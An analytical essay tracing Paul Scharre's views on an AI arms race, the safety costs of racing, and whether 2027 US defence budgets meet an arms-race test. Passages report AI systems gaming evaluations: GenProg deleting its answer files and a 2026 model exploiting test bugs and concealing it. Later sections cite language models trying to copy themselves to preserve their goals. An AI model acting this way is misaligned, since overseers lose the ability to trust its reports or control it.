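# Paul Scharre's AI arms race arguments of 2019 and 2021, and how they held up

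## What did Scharre warn of in 2019?

"AI arms race" is the popular name for the contest among states, above all the United States, China and Russia, to turn artificial intelligence into military and economic power. Paul Scharre is an analyst at the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank. According to CNAS's *Paul Scharre* page, he led a reconnaissance team in the US Army's 3rd Ranger Battalion and served in Iraq and Afghanistan. Later, at the Pentagon, he led the working group that drafted Directive 3000.09, the department's policy on autonomy in weapons. His first book, *Army of None* (2018), is about autonomous weapons.

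In *Killer Apps*, published in Foreign Affairs in the spring of 2019, Scharre argued that countries have less to fear from losing the AI race than from the perception of a race, which would push them all to deploy unsafe AI systems. He also wrote at length about other harms, such as Chinese surveillance in Xinjiang and faked video, but those would exist without a race. In *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory* (2021), he denied that an AI arms race was under way but kept the warning about safety.

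### The setting, 2017 to 2019

Scharre opened with Vladimir Putin, who told Russian students on 1 September 2017 that whoever leads in AI will "become the ruler of the world". In *Vladimir Putin Says Whoever Leads in Artificial Intelligence Will Rule the World*, Meyer (2017) also reported Putin's less famous mention of "threats that are difficult to predict". Six weeks before Putin spoke, China's State Council set a goal in its *New Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan* (2017, translated by DigiChina) of making China "the world's primary AI innovation center" by 2030.

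The United States responded in February 2019, when President Trump signed *Maintaining American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (2019), the executive order that created the American AI Initiative. None of the order's six objectives is safety research, though one is to set technical standards that make AI systems harder to attack. The Department of Defense published a summary of its AI strategy the same month, warning that Chinese and Russian investments could erode America's military advantages. The department also promised to fund AI systems with a lower risk of accidents and to develop new methods of test, evaluation, verification and validation (TEVV), the checks a military system should pass before it enters service.

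Chinese planners had also called for "safe, reliable, and controllable" AI, so both governments had endorsed safety in writing before Scharre published his warning. He worried that officials might set safety aside once they thought the other country was ahead.

Scharre's example of the wrong attitude was Michael Griffin, then the Pentagon's under secretary for research and engineering. Griffin told a Washington conference on 9 April 2018, "There might be an artificial intelligence arms race, but we're not yet in it" (C4ISRNET, 2018). Scharre complained that Griffin showed no concern for the risks, or even awareness of them. That is a little harsh, since Griffin at least acknowledged that the technology was immature, calling AI "an infant" at the same event, according to ExecutiveGov's *US should explore potential use of AI tech in national security efforts*. But he concluded that America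 could not leave the advantages to others, so most of the complaint stands.

Griffin made another remark that day that illustrates Scharre's point better, though Scharre left it out. Complaining about the Pentagon's slow purchasing rules, Griffin told the audience that "we can either maintain this process or maintain preeminence", and probably not both. He did not mention safety tests in that remark, but his argument was the kind Scharre feared, that procedure must give way because rivals are catching up.

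### From a belief to an accident

Scharre called the AI of 2019 "powerful but unreliable" because it could beat people at a task in familiar conditions and then fail without warning in unfamiliar ones. He argued that a government with enough time would test such a system, but that officials who believe a rival is rushing fear falling behind, so they cut the testing short and field the system early. The system then fails in a situation that nobody tested. If it is a weapon or a cyberattack tool, the failure can harm the country that fielded it as well as the target, and may start a fight that neither wanted.

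Scharre warned of a race to the bottom on safety, in which rivals cut testing and safeguards because each fears that the other will deploy first.

The belief alone is enough to cause this. Scharre said explicitly that the pressure exists even if other countries "aren't on the brink of major AI breakthroughs". Showing that China, say, is years behind therefore doesn't answer his argument. An American official who thinks China is close will cut the same corners even if that is wrong. A mistaken belief can also become true, since Chinese officials who see the Americans hurrying then have a real reason to hurry too. *Military Applications of Artificial Intelligence*, a discussion paper from that July (Scharre, 2019), uses the standard term for this, a security dilemma, in which each state acts to make itself safer and all of them end up less safe.

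Scharre gave the example of a government developing an AI system that can break into an adversary's computer networks undetected. Whoever deploys such a tool first gains a huge advantage. The government suspects its adversary is building one too, so it feels compelled to shorten testing and deploy early.

Suppose the tool needs twelve months of testing, but the agency in charge believes its rival will have one ready in eight. If the agency stops testing after seven months to finish first, the tool will still have any faults that the other five months would have exposed. The agency will have accepted those faults for nothing if the rival had no such program. If the rival did have one and hears the news, it will have a strong reason to stop its own tests at once.

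A defender of speed could fairly reply that going first may bring an advantage large enough to justify some risk of failure, and that commanders make such trades all the time. Scharre did not estimate how likely a failure is or how much harm it would do, so he could not show that the trade is usually a bad one. He did give a reason to expect governments to underestimate the risk, which is that officials may not see the faults in their own systems. He recounted that in 2018, investigators at the US Government Accountability Office (GAO) found American weapons full of security holes that an attacker could exploit with fairly simple tools. The weapons programs' managers had not known about the holes, and when they heard of them they dismissed the tests as unrealistic.

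The GAO case also shows the weakest part of the essay's argument. Those managers neglected security without any race pushing them to, and Scharre himself wrote that digital security is "too often an afterthought". He gave only one sentence of support for the claim that competition, rather than laziness or cost, makes governments test less. It asserted that competition had already had this effect on makers of self-driving cars. In 2019 he had good evidence that AI fails, but little that racing makes states field it too soon. Anyone who checks his warning against later events has to separate the safety steps that governments skipped out of fear of a rival from the ones they would have skipped anyway.

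Testing is an obvious place to save time, because AI often takes longer and costs more to test than conventional hardware. In the July paper, Scharre contrasted armies with Waymo, the self-driving car company, which had driven more than 10 million miles on public roads and was simulating another 10 million every day. Armies have almost no equivalent data about war, because war is rare, so even after unhurried testing they cannot know how a system will perform in combat until the combat starts.

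### The evidence that AI is unreliable

One of Scharre's examples is a program that deleted the answers researchers were grading it against. The story comes from *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018). The program, GenProg, repairs faulty software by imitating evolution. It makes many variants of the code, scores each one, and breeds new variants from the best. In this experiment, the score measured how closely a variant's output matched the correct output, which the researchers kept in text files. After several generations, one variant deleted those files. With nothing left to compare against, the scoring function gave a perfect score to that variant and all the others, although the programs were still broken.

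Any system that searches for a high score has this weakness, including the neural networks behind the AI boom that Scharre was describing, though GenProg is not one itself. Lehman and colleagues report that somebody inspected the suspiciously perfect programs by hand, and that in this and similar cases the researchers changed the scoring or banned the trick. A hurried government gives up the time for that kind of inspection.

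Far more capable systems still do this. In 2026 METR, an independent group that evaluates AI models, found that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol exploited bugs in its test environment, extracted hidden solutions and then tried to hide what it had done, as The Decoder reported in *OpenAI's new flagship model GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests*. METR's estimate of how long a task the model could handle ranged from 11.3 hours to more than 270, depending on how METR treated the cheating. Asking a model not to cheat may not help. According to *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026), from the research nonprofit MIRI, the rate of cheating in one test was 80% with the original instructions and 95% with a request to use only methods the task's designer likely intended.

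Scharre's second kind of evidence was the adversarial example, an input that an attacker has altered to make an AI system misread it. For *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples* (2017), Athalye and colleagues 3D-printed a turtle with a pattern on its shell that made an image classifier label it a rifle from most angles. In *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification* (2017), another team reported that black and white stickers on a stop sign made a neural network mistake it for a 45-mile-an-hour speed limit sign in 100% of laboratory images and 84.8% of video frames filmed from a moving vehicle.

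Scharre's general point, that nobody knew how to make these systems fully immune, has held up well. Later in 2019, the review *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* still listed defences against objects like the turtle among the important directions for research. Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues wrote in *Adversarial Machine Learning*, a 2025 survey for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, that machine learning was still vulnerable to attacks that can cause "spectacular failures".

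Scharre's third example was a software failure that did not involve AI. In February 2007, six F-22 fighters left Hawaii for Okinawa on the aircraft's first overseas deployment. When they crossed the International Date Line, a software fault crippled their navigation and hindered their communications. According to The Honolulu Advertiser's *Raptor glitches being fixed* (2007), several pilots tried and failed to reboot, and the jets flew back to Hawaii accompanied by tanker aircraft as a precaution. Engineers found the fault within hours and fixed it in days. Scharre wrote that the planes were "nearly stranded over the Pacific", which is more dramatic than the newspaper's account.

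Scharre concluded that no test programme catches everything. An Air Force colonel told reporters much the same at the time, saying that you don't see "the rubber hit the road" until you really fly the airplane. This supports the claim that complex systems fail in places where nobody looked, but it also means that a later failure in a military AI system will not, by itself, prove that anybody rushed.

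### What he wanted governments to do

Scharre took it as certain that armies would adopt AI. His remedies concern how they adopt it, and he did not ask anyone to stop.

Scharre began with funding. The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency, the Pentagon's research arm, planned to spend $2 billion over five years on AI Next, a programme aimed partly at the limitations of existing AI. Scharre wanted the White House to go further and add safety research to the American AI Initiative, from which the executive order had omitted it. He also wanted testers to check whether a system still works while an enemy is trying to defeat it, not only whether it meets its specification. For that he proposed red teams, groups that play the attacker, in the Defense Department, the Department of Homeland Security and the intelligence agencies.

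Scharre also argued that officials should talk less about an arms race, because such talk "could easily become self-fulfilling". He wanted the United States to open discussions with China and Russia about which uses of AI carry unacceptable risks of escalation or loss of control. He admitted that such cooperation had a mixed record. His precedent was the Cold War, when Washington and Moscow agreed to limit some nuclear delivery systems that both considered destabilising.

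Scharre's advice about rhetoric fits poorly with the rest of the essay. He called China a "global powerhouse in AI", warned that the United States could lose its military advantage even if it kept its lead in the technology, and described more investment as the logical response to the threat of another country winning. Those passages could make an official more inclined to rush.

### An arms race, or only the idea of one?

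The subtitle of *Killer Apps* is "The Real Dangers of an AI Arms Race", yet in the second paragraph Scharre wrote that the arms race narrative "reflects a mistaken view of the risks". He was referring to the idea that the worst outcome is to come second. He did not deny in *Killer Apps* that states were competing, and he used the word "race" freely himself.

Other writers questioned whether the "arms race" label was accurate, whereas Scharre asked how it affects the people who believe it. Elsa Kania challenged the label in Defense One's *The Pursuit of AI Is More Than an Arms Race* (2018), eleven days after Griffin's speech. In *Dealing realistically with the artificial intelligence revolution*, published in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, Mecklin (2019) argued that the comparison with the nuclear arms race was misleading because AI is many technologies and most of their uses are probably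 civilian.

Scharre also wrote that "there's no need to fear a robot uprising" and that the real threat would come from humans. In 2019 that was a sensible way to keep generals' attention. But it leaves him having to defend treating AI failures as a single category of unreliability, because a model that copies from the answer key and hides the evidence is unreliable in a different way from a fighter jet whose computers fail when it crosses the International Date Line.

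Scharre attached no dates or probabilities to any of this. Later events can still test these claims:

1. Governments that believe a rival is rushing will shorten the testing of military and cyber AI, even when the rival is nowhere near a breakthrough.
2. Official talk of an arms race will encourage other countries to cut corners, and so help to create the race.
3. AI systems will go on failing in unfamiliar conditions and under attack, with no complete defence.
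4. When a government fields an AI system too early, the failure will hurt that government as well as its opponents.
5. Without deliberate effort, unprotected AI systems will become widespread.
6. Rival states can still agree on some limits or safety measures.
7. The serious harm will come from human decisions, and not from AI systems acting against the people who run them.

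## Did Scharre change his mind?

Scharre's position changed much less between 2019 and 2021 than his titles suggest. The titles go from warning of an AI arms race in 2019 to debunking one in June 2021, when *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory* appeared in an academic journal, the Texas National Security Review. He became stricter about what counts as an arms race, but he still warned about the possible effects of believing in one. Some years later, he revised his dismissal of the idea that AI systems might act against the people who run them.

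### What he put in place of the arms race

Scharre rejected the label "arms race" for two reasons. Scholars usually reserve it for rivals whose military spending is growing abnormally fast, and spending on military AI was far too small to qualify. He also argued that AI is a general-purpose technology with uses across the economy, like electricity or the internal combustion engine, rather than a weapon.

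Countries may well be racing to adopt AI, and Scharre thought the slow adopters would lose out. Between 1830 and 1890, output per person more than doubled in Britain and Germany, which industrialised early, but rose by only 7% in Russia. However, he expected most of the long-term advantage from AI to come from civilian uses, so "arms race" is the wrong term for this competition.

Scharre preferred to call the rivalry a security dilemma. The political scientist Robert Jervis wrote in 1978 that many of a state's efforts to protect itself "decrease the security of others". Charles Glaser, another political scientist, later asked why that should be bad, since a less secure rival may be easier to deter. The harm comes from the rival's response, which can leave both sides with the same military balance as before and less money for everything else. Glaser argued that arming is still sometimes the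 right choice for a state that knows its rival will arm too.

Calling the AI competition a security dilemma doesn't by itself give anyone a reason to hold back. Scharre still had to show that the competition could leave both sides worse off.

Scharre answered that a new weapon can make war itself worse. Germany took up chemical weapons in the First World War partly because it feared that France was making progress with poison gas. Soldiers on both sides suffered more as a result, and neither side gained a significant advantage. That kind of harm doesn't depend on how much anyone spends. Scharre thought AI could cause it by making war too fast for people to control and by leaving armies with systems that nobody had properly tested.

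### An arms race in speed

In 2016 Robert Work, then the US deputy secretary of defense, asked what America would do if its competitors "go to Terminators" that make faster decisions, "even if they're bad". Suppose one navy lets software decide when to fire, and it decides in a second while the other navy's officers take a minute. The second navy has to automate too, or lose. Once it does, the first navy loses its edge and has a reason to automate the next decision. Both navies end up with less control over their own weapons and no advantage over each other.

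Scharre called this an arms race in speed. Warships already have automatic modes for shooting down incoming missiles, and he did not object to those. He feared that the same pressure for speed would spread automation to the rest of the battlefield, until political leaders could no longer keep up with their own forces or call them off.

In the July 2019 discussion paper, Scharre took the stock market as his model. He described the "flash crash" of May 2010, when automated trading helped to wipe nearly 10% off the US market in minutes. Two years later, a runaway algorithm at the trading firm Knight Capital lost $460 million in 45 minutes. Regulators now use circuit breakers, which suspend trading in a stock when its price moves too quickly. These tripped more than 1,200 times on one day in 2015. War has no regulator, so each army would have to build such limits into its own systems and hope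 that its enemies had done the same.

The analogy is weaker than it looks, because armies badly want to keep control of their forces, as Scharre acknowledged, and a trading firm has less to lose if its systems go wrong for a minute. In December 2025 he told 80,000 Hours, a careers charity, that "there aren't really historical examples of accidental wars". He also guessed that battles too fast for people to manage were 30 or 40 years away, though he expected the change much sooner in cyberspace. A few years without a "flash war" are therefore almost no evidence about whether he is right.

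It is also a little awkward that Scharre describes an arms race in an article written to debunk the idea of one. He justified the phrase by citing biology, where it can mean predators and prey evolving against each other, but admitted that this doesn't meet the usual definition in security studies.

### How a slow army can still rush

Scharre argued that the Pentagon could move too fast on a weapon even though it is usually slow to buy them. The process has many stages, he said, from research and prototypes to production, testing and fielding, and a military can be slow in most of them and still skimp on one.

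The F-35 fighter took 25 years from conception to first operational deployment. Yet the Defense Department put it into production before its first test flight, a decision that Frank Kendall, the department's top acquisition official, later called "acquisition malpractice". Delays may even encourage such shortcuts, since the managers of a late programme have more reason to save time.

His other case is the V-22 Osprey, which takes off like a helicopter and then tilts its rotors to fly like an aeroplane. Four crashes during its development killed 30 servicemembers. Engineers had planned 103 tests of vortex ring state, in which a rotor descends into its own turbulent air and loses lift, but the programme ran only 33 because of schedule pressure. In April 2000, vortex ring state caused a crash that killed 19 people. The programme's manager said afterwards that "meeting a funding deadline was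 more important" than finishing the tests.

Scharre added that armies are used to accidents. Accidents caused nearly a third of all deaths among US servicemembers from 2006 to 2020, which he described as business as usual. Officials also don't always know what risk they are taking. Nobody at the Pentagon decided that the Osprey was worth 30 lives, because the death toll wasn't known in advance. He also pointed to the 1986 explosion of the space shuttle Challenger, which some scholars blame partly on an organisation that had distorted its own view of the danger.

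The V-22 is good evidence that skipping tests kills people, but not that foreign rivals make armies skip them. The manager blamed a funding deadline, and Scharre did not trace the F-35 decision to fear of another country either. The 2019 essay has the same gap, because its examples of careless weapons managers did not involve a race.

He again used companies as evidence of the effect of rivalry. He suggested that the rush to market may have contributed to accidents with self-driving cars and airliners, and cited a newspaper report about Boeing hurrying its 737 Max to beat Airbus. He inferred that armies afraid of a rival would behave similarly. That is plausible, because fear of a rival is a common reason for setting a deadline, but in 2021 he still had no example of an army that had fielded faulty AI because it feared a rival.

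He did show that the United States had little room to cut back on testing. In 2019 the RAND Corporation, a research institute, assessed the Pentagon's AI work at Congress's request. It found that the existing checks were "nowhere close to ensuring the performance and safety of AI applications".

### Reversal or refinement?

| | *Killer Apps* (2019) | The 2021 article |
|---|---|---|
| Is there an arms race? | The idea "reflects a mistaken view of the risks", but he used "race" freely | No, though there is a security dilemma |
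| Which harms? | Military accidents, surveillance, faked video, weak digital security | Faster war and military accidents |
| Why would governments field unsafe AI? | They believe that rivals are rushing | The same, helped along by schedules and a tolerance for accidents |
| What does speed do? | It gives AI an advantage in battle | It also pushes rivals to give up human control |
| What should officials say? | Less about an arms race, more about reliability | The same, with money for testing to prove that they mean it |
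| Can rivals cooperate? | Perhaps, so start talks with China and Russia | Perhaps, but they may not act in good faith |

The argument that Scharre changed his mind relies on the first row. Readers could easily have concluded from the 2019 essay, but not from the 2021 article, that an AI arms race was under way. Both pieces quote Michael Griffin's remark that America was not yet in an AI arms race. By 2021 Scharre agreed with him, but even in 2019 he had criticized Griffin only for ignoring the risks.

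The dates are strong evidence against a reversal. Scharre wrote in the July 2019 paper, only three months after *Killer Apps*, that the situation "does not resemble previous arms races". The paper already contains the arguments about general-purpose technology, the security dilemma, an arms race in speed and a race to the bottom on safety. He cited *Killer Apps* for the last of these, so he probably had not abandoned that essay. He had raised the worry about speed before either article, when he warned of a "flash war" in Foreign Policy (2018).

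This reading also makes better sense of the 2019 essay. Scharre warned in it that talk of an arms race could become self-fulfilling, which implies that a race had not yet begun.

Other specialists read him this way before the 2021 article appeared. Horowitz, Kahn and colleagues introduced a set of essays, including one by Scharre, in *Policy Roundtable*. They thought the language of an arms race might be inappropriate, warned that believing in one was dangerous anyway, and quoted *Killer Apps* in support. Nearly 88% of the participants at their colloquium thought an arms race over military AI was at least somewhat likely within 15 years. Scharre's view was compatible with the participants' forecast, because he denied only that an arms race existed "at present".

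Scharre refined his terms in the 2021 article, and the change of audience probably explains much of the difference in tone. He adapted parts of that article from his doctoral thesis, and scholars of arms races expect a definition that a magazine reader would skip.

### Winning without an arms race

The new terms may not make anyone safer, because an official who talks about a "competition" that America has to win may hurry just as much as one who talks about an "arms race".

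Scharre's writing in 2023 gives some grounds for that objection. His second book, *Four Battlegrounds*, covers four things he thought countries were competing over: data, computing hardware, talent, and the institutions needed to use them well. In *The AI Battlefield* (2023), a profile by his old university, WashU, he called the book "a blueprint for how the U.S. can maintain a leadership position". Siddarth (2023), in *Reimagining Democracy's Defense*, noted that he "carefully sidesteps" the term "arms race" while describing a race to lead in AI and to write the rules of the next century. She argued that arms races rarely go together with advances in governance, and that avoiding the label does little to change that.

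The same goal of winning appears in Scharre's *America Can Win the AI Race* (*Foreign Affairs*, 2023). Magazine editors often write headlines, so he may not have chosen the title. But the essay itself advises a United States that "wants to win the AI competition" to approach Beijing carefully.

In the Council on Foreign Relations' *Artificial Intelligence and Great Power Competition, With Paul Scharre*, the host asked Scharre what winning would mean. He answered that leading in the technology isn't enough, because countries also have to find the best ways of using it. Americans invented the aeroplane, but this gave them no meaningful advantage by the Second World War. The United States and Japan did well with aircraft carriers because they worked out how to use them, while Britain had the same technology and fell behind because of squabbles within its armed forces.

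Later in that conversation he said that the United States would have to "move faster and be more effective than adversaries like China" in bringing AI into its military. In 2021 he had criticised American officials for this kind of talk, arguing that stressing speed could feed a rush to field unsafe systems. He could reply that he wanted faster purchasing, not shorter tests, a distinction he had drawn when discussing the F-35, but a Chinese planner who heard the remark would have no way of knowing that.

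In a letter introducing its summer issue, the editor of Foreign Policy misleadingly wrote that Scharre "likens the current race for supremacy in AI to the nuclear race". *AI's Gatekeepers Aren't Prepared for What's Coming* (2023), the essay the editor was describing, opens with a comparison about who gets the technology. AI might end up in a few hands, as nuclear weapons did, or spread everywhere, as smartphones have. This does not imply that the United States and China are building up AI as the United States and the Soviet Union once built up warheads.

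Scharre's answer stayed the same when people asked him directly. In an interview with the Carnegie Council about six years after his first book came out, he apologised for being "a little bit pedantic" and said that "we are not in an arms race", though he did say that the technology companies were racing one another. He told 80,000 Hours that the rivalry between the American and Chinese militaries was "clearly not an arms race" in the academic sense, and called it an adoption competition.

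He reasoned that a country's lead in AI research hardly matters if its military is slow to use the results. If American companies are six to twelve months ahead of Chinese ones, but the US military is five or ten years behind those companies, then the military that adopts AI well will beat the one whose country invented it.

This is a sensible correction to the usual focus on which country has the best model. But the safety problem remains, and it may be worse in a contest over adoption, which puts pressure on the last steps before a system enters service, including testing.

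Scharre still believed in that pressure in 2025, but he now applied it mainly to China. He worried that the Chinese military might take more risks in testing because it "feels behind", which is almost the same argument as in *Killer Apps*. He also said officers might field a faulty drone simply because Xi Jinping had ordered it, a risk that has nothing to do with a race. By contrast, he said the US military had "pretty robust procedures" for testing new weapons. He was talking about weapons in general, but his assessment was much more favorable than the RAND finding he had quoted four years earlier.

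### Loss of control

Scharre dismissed the idea of a robot uprising in 2019. His 2021 article discusses losing control of a war at length, but by this he meant that machines would act too quickly for people to follow, not that they would have aims of their own.

By 2023, Scharre had begun to sound different. He told TIME that some future AI systems might be "simply too dangerous to build or deploy". In his Foreign Policy essay that summer, he stated flatly that nobody knew how to make the most advanced models reliably safe.

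By December 2025 he had gone further, telling 80,000 Hours that it was "kind of bonkers" to doubt that artificial general intelligence, meaning AI with abilities as broad as a person's, could transform society within a few decades. Things he had once expected by about 2040 were already happening. He also took seriously the possibility of malicious software that thinks for itself. Self-replicating programs have existed since the 1980s, and language models had occasionally tried to copy themselves to preserve their goals. He thought the models were not yet good enough at software engineering to succeed, but that they would certainly improve. He wanted the leading AI companies to show what they were doing to prevent deception and escape, so that other companies would follow their example.

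That is a real but incomplete departure from 2019. He was still most frightened by what people might do with AI, such as designing a biological weapon. He was impatient with stories in which a superintelligent system takes over the world, because the people telling them seldom explain how. In *Killer Apps* he had already wanted talks with China and Russia about uses of AI that carried a risk of "loss of control", though he had weapons in mind.

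Still, he complained in the interview that his national security colleagues will spend months on a hypothetical nuclear war, yet dismiss the idea of an AI agent escaping from a laboratory by telling him he watches too many films. His line about the robot uprising had encouraged the same reaction. He compared their dismissal to the way people laughed at drone swarms 15 years earlier, and he expected his colleagues to change their minds.

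The change matters for his remedy as well as his list of dangers. In both articles, his main answer to unsafe AI was better testing, which works when tests reveal the faults but works less well when a system can deceive its testers.

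## Does US–China military competition now meet his test of an arms race?

US–China military competition does not meet Scharre's test, judging by the money Congress had approved by early December 2026. But the Trump administration asked for far more. Its fiscal 2027 request would easily have met the American half of the test, and would also have weakened Scharre's argument that military AI spending is too small to count as an arms race.

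### The test and how Scharre applied it

Scharre took his definition of an arms race from a 1979 article by the political scientist Michael Wallace. Wallace defined it as abnormally fast, simultaneous growth in the military spending of two or more countries, caused by their rivalry rather than domestic factors. Military budgets had historically grown by 4 to 5% a year after inflation, but in an arms race they grow by more than 10%, and sometimes by 20 or 25%. The rivals must also have "roughly comparable" capabilities, and their foreign and defence policies must depend heavily on each other.

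Under this definition, a country can modernise its forces with a particular rival in mind without being in an arms race. Scharre acknowledged in *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory* that other scholars use different thresholds, or none.

He thought the United States and China arguably met the strength and interdependence conditions, so his argument depended on spending. He cited a Bloomberg Government estimate that the Pentagon had budgeted $5 billion for AI research and development in fiscal 2020, about 0.7% of its budget of more than $700 billion. In December 2025 he told 80,000 Hours that the share was about 1% and drew the same conclusion. He again credited Bloomberg, for work done "a couple years ago", so he may only have been rounding up the old estimate.

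Wallace's test measures growth in the whole military budget, whereas Scharre's 0.7% is AI's share of that budget. His argument still holds, because spending that small can't change the total much. A $700 billion budget that grows by 5% gains $35 billion. To raise the growth rate to 10% through AI alone, the Pentagon would have had to add another $35 billion to its AI spending, making it eight times the previous year's.

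Scharre's figures covered only the United States. His test requires both rivals to be spending abnormally, so American figures alone are enough to rule out an arms race but not to establish one.

### How fast is American spending growing?

The Congressional Research Service put the Pentagon's request for fiscal 2027, which began in October 2026, at $1.45 trillion, though officials usually quote $1.5 trillion for defence. The Pentagon's request was $440.9 billion, or 44%, more than the $1.01 trillion enacted for 2026. If prices rise by 3%, the real increase is about 40%, well above the highest rates Wallace associated with arms races.

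However, $350 billion of the request depended on a separate bill. The administration wanted Congress to pass that bill through reconciliation, a procedure that lets the Senate approve budget measures by a simple majority. Without the $350 billion, the increase falls to about 9% before inflation, which is below Wallace's threshold.

The choice of baseline matters almost as much. House Appropriations Committee Democrats reported that the House's annual defence bill came to $1,072 billion, an increase of $234 billion, which implies growth of 28%.

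| What is being compared | Fiscal 2026 | Fiscal 2027 | Growth before inflation |
|---|---|---|---|
| The full Pentagon request | $1.01 trillion | $1.45 trillion | 44% |
| The request without the $350 billion | $1.01 trillion | $1.10 trillion | 9% |
| The annual defence bill alone (House version) | $838 billion | $1,072 billion | 28% |

The 9% and 28% figures differ mainly because the Pentagon probably also received a large sum through reconciliation in 2026, which the annual bill leaves out. The 9% is the fairer figure because Wallace was interested in what countries spend on their forces, and it makes no difference to China which bill the money came from.

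Wallace also defined an arms race by outlays, meaning money spent, while all these figures are permissions to spend. The difference matters for the $350 billion in the reconciliation bill. Jules Hurst, the Pentagon's acting comptroller, told reporters that officials had put programmes there partly to have more flexibility about when to commit the funds. Even if Congress had approved everything, the 44% jump would probably have been spread over several years of outlays.

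Congress did not approve everything. Three weeks before the fiscal year began, it had made only incremental progress on the base request and had not acted on the $350 billion, according to Breaking Defense (2026). In November, Mike Rogers, the Republican chairman of the House Armed Services Committee, said a reconciliation bill of that size was "not going to happen", according to Newsroom America's *Senate appropriators unveil $1.1T Pentagon spending bill* (2026). Beinart (2026), in *Coons*, reported that the top Democrat on the Senate's defence spending subcommittee expected a final total closer to $1 trillion. If that total covers the same things as the 2026 figure, spending would hardly grow.

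*December deadline to avoid US government shutdown looms* (Trapnell, 2026) reported that Congress had not finished its annual spending bills by the end of November and that a stopgap was funding the government until 11 December. On 7 December the Senate was still assembling a year-end package, and nobody knew whether the House would accept it, *Congress Struggles to Finalize a Plan to Avert a Shutdown* (Rosenberg, 2026) reported. Because stopgaps keep agencies at existing funding levels, the increase written into law for 2027 was roughly zero at that point.

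A single large increase might not amount to an arms race anyway. Scharre described rivals "locked in spiraling defense spending", each devoting a growing share of its national wealth to defense for little gain. The Senate Appropriations Committee, in its *Explanatory Statement for the Department of Defense Appropriations Bill, 2027*, called its proposal the largest annual investment of its kind in American history in real terms. But the committee put that at 3.22% of GDP, substantially below the Cold War average. It also complained that earlier budget requests had not kept up with inflation, so part of the increase makes up for that shortfall.

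### How much of it is AI?

MeriTalk reported that the request included $58.5 billion for AI and joint command and control, the systems that connect commanders, sensors and weapons across the armed services. The Pentagon also requested $54.6 billion for the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group, an office set up in 2025 to find and integrate drones and other autonomous systems. That would have been about 240 times the $225.9 million the group received in 2026.

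These sums are 4.0% and 3.8% of the $1.45 trillion request. Together they make up 7.8%, eleven times the share Scharre calculated in 2021, and equal 11% of the 2026 budget. If all of that were new money for AI, it alone would raise American military spending by about 8% after inflation. That would be close to Wallace's threshold, and Scharre could no longer say that AI spending was "nowhere near large enough".

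That is the most generous way to count, since $46 billion of the $58.5 billion is for a multi-year effort to build what MeriTalk called a "sovereign AI arsenal" and so isn't really one year's spending. The remaining $12.5 billion, which supports systems such as the Maven Smart System, is about 0.9% of the request, almost exactly the share Scharre gave.

Most of the other sum is for drones, which don't necessarily use much AI. Scharre pointed out in the interview that people still fly most of the drones on the front lines in Ukraine by remote control. In DefenseScoop's *DOD moves to make its largest-ever investment in drones and anti-drone weapons*, Hurst described a request of $53.6 billion for "autonomy, drone platforms and contested logistics" (supplying troops under attack). MeriTalk gave the same figure for a programme called Drone Dominance, and the Group was to get the same amount from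 the reconciliation bill. All three figures probably refer to largely the same money, so adding them up would count it more than once.

The 240-fold increase is misleading too, because the Pentagon was already buying drones through other offices. It had requested $13.4 billion for autonomous systems in 2026. The 2027 request is four times that amount, which is still a very large increase.

Only $1 billion of the Group's money was in the ordinary budget, according to Breaking Defense's *Pentagon officials broadly detail $55 billion drone plan under DAWG*, though that alone would more than quadruple its funding. In its *Defense, 2027* summary, the Senate Appropriations Committee added $3 billion for the Group's work, spread across the armed services. This is a large commitment by 2026 standards, but small next to what the Pentagon wanted.

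Scharre gave 80,000 Hours a cruder test, which was to judge priorities by spending. When defence leaders call AI their number one priority, he said, the budget shows otherwise: "Your Joint Strike Fighter is your number one priority." By that measure the administration did change course. It requested about four times as much for AI and command and control as the roughly $14 billion that the Senate committee's draft provides for the Joint Strike Fighter, or F-35. The senators' priorities were more traditional, since their summary lists $6.2 billion for drones and defences against them, less than half of the F-35's total, though other parts of the bill may well pay for drones too.

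Someone who wants to call this an arms race could object that Scharre should apply his test to military AI alone rather than to all defence spending. One of his own classic examples is the naval race between Britain and Germany before the First World War, which people usually judge by battleships. Military AI has probably grown at the rates Wallace had in mind. Growing from $5 billion in 2020 to $12.5 billion in 2027 would take 14% a year, and reaching $58.5 billion would take 42%. These rates are rough guides at best, because Bloomberg counted only research and development and so the categories don't match.

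Scharre could answer that funding for any new technology grows quickly from a small base, and that Wallace deliberately excluded ordinary modernisation. That was a good answer when the sum was $5 billion, but it would be much less convincing if Congress approved a budget like the one the administration requested.

### Is China the reason?

Wallace's test also requires that the rivalry cause the growth. The Senate committee named China first among the threats behind its bill, followed by Russia, Iran and North Korea. It also wrote that American military operations in 2026 had exposed how low US munitions stocks were. Its draft includes $47.2 billion for additional munitions, far more than it lists for drones.

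Much of the pressure came from the war with Iran. In June the White House asked for another $87.6 billion, including $67.1 billion for the Pentagon. Most of it was for urgent needs related to the Iran war, according to CSIS's *Tracking FY 2027 Defense Appropriations, Reconciliation, and the Supplemental Request*. Rogers spoke of a hole in the defence budget "that Venezuela and Iran have created". Lieutenant General Steven Whitney, who helped present the Pentagon's request, pointed to what Ukraine had achieved with drones at low cost.

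China is also a factor in the American increase. The Autonomous Warfare Group took over Replicator, a Biden-era programme to buy thousands of cheap drones, particularly for use in the Pacific. The Senate draft includes $1 billion for security partnerships with Taiwan and the Philippines. But Patriot interceptors work against both Iranian and Chinese missiles, so nobody can say how much of the increase is a response to China.

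Whether China meets the test is even harder to judge. Scharre said that even the Pentagon has no good internal answer to how much it spends on AI, and an outsider's estimate of the Chinese military's spending deserves less confidence still. This uncertainty doesn't change the result for 2027, because the United States has already failed the test. If Congress passed something close to the full request, the result would depend on China's spending.

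Scharre told 80,000 Hours that China was undertaking a "massive" nuclear build-up, probably in part because it feared that American drones, satellites and other technology made its weapons vulnerable. AI could add to that fear by helping an enemy find mobile missile launchers. Scharre considered it extremely unlikely that any country could destroy all of another's nuclear weapons in a first strike, but a government that fears such a strike may build more missiles anyway. American analysts already think the United States needs enough weapons to counter Russia and China together, and if it gets them, both countries will want more.

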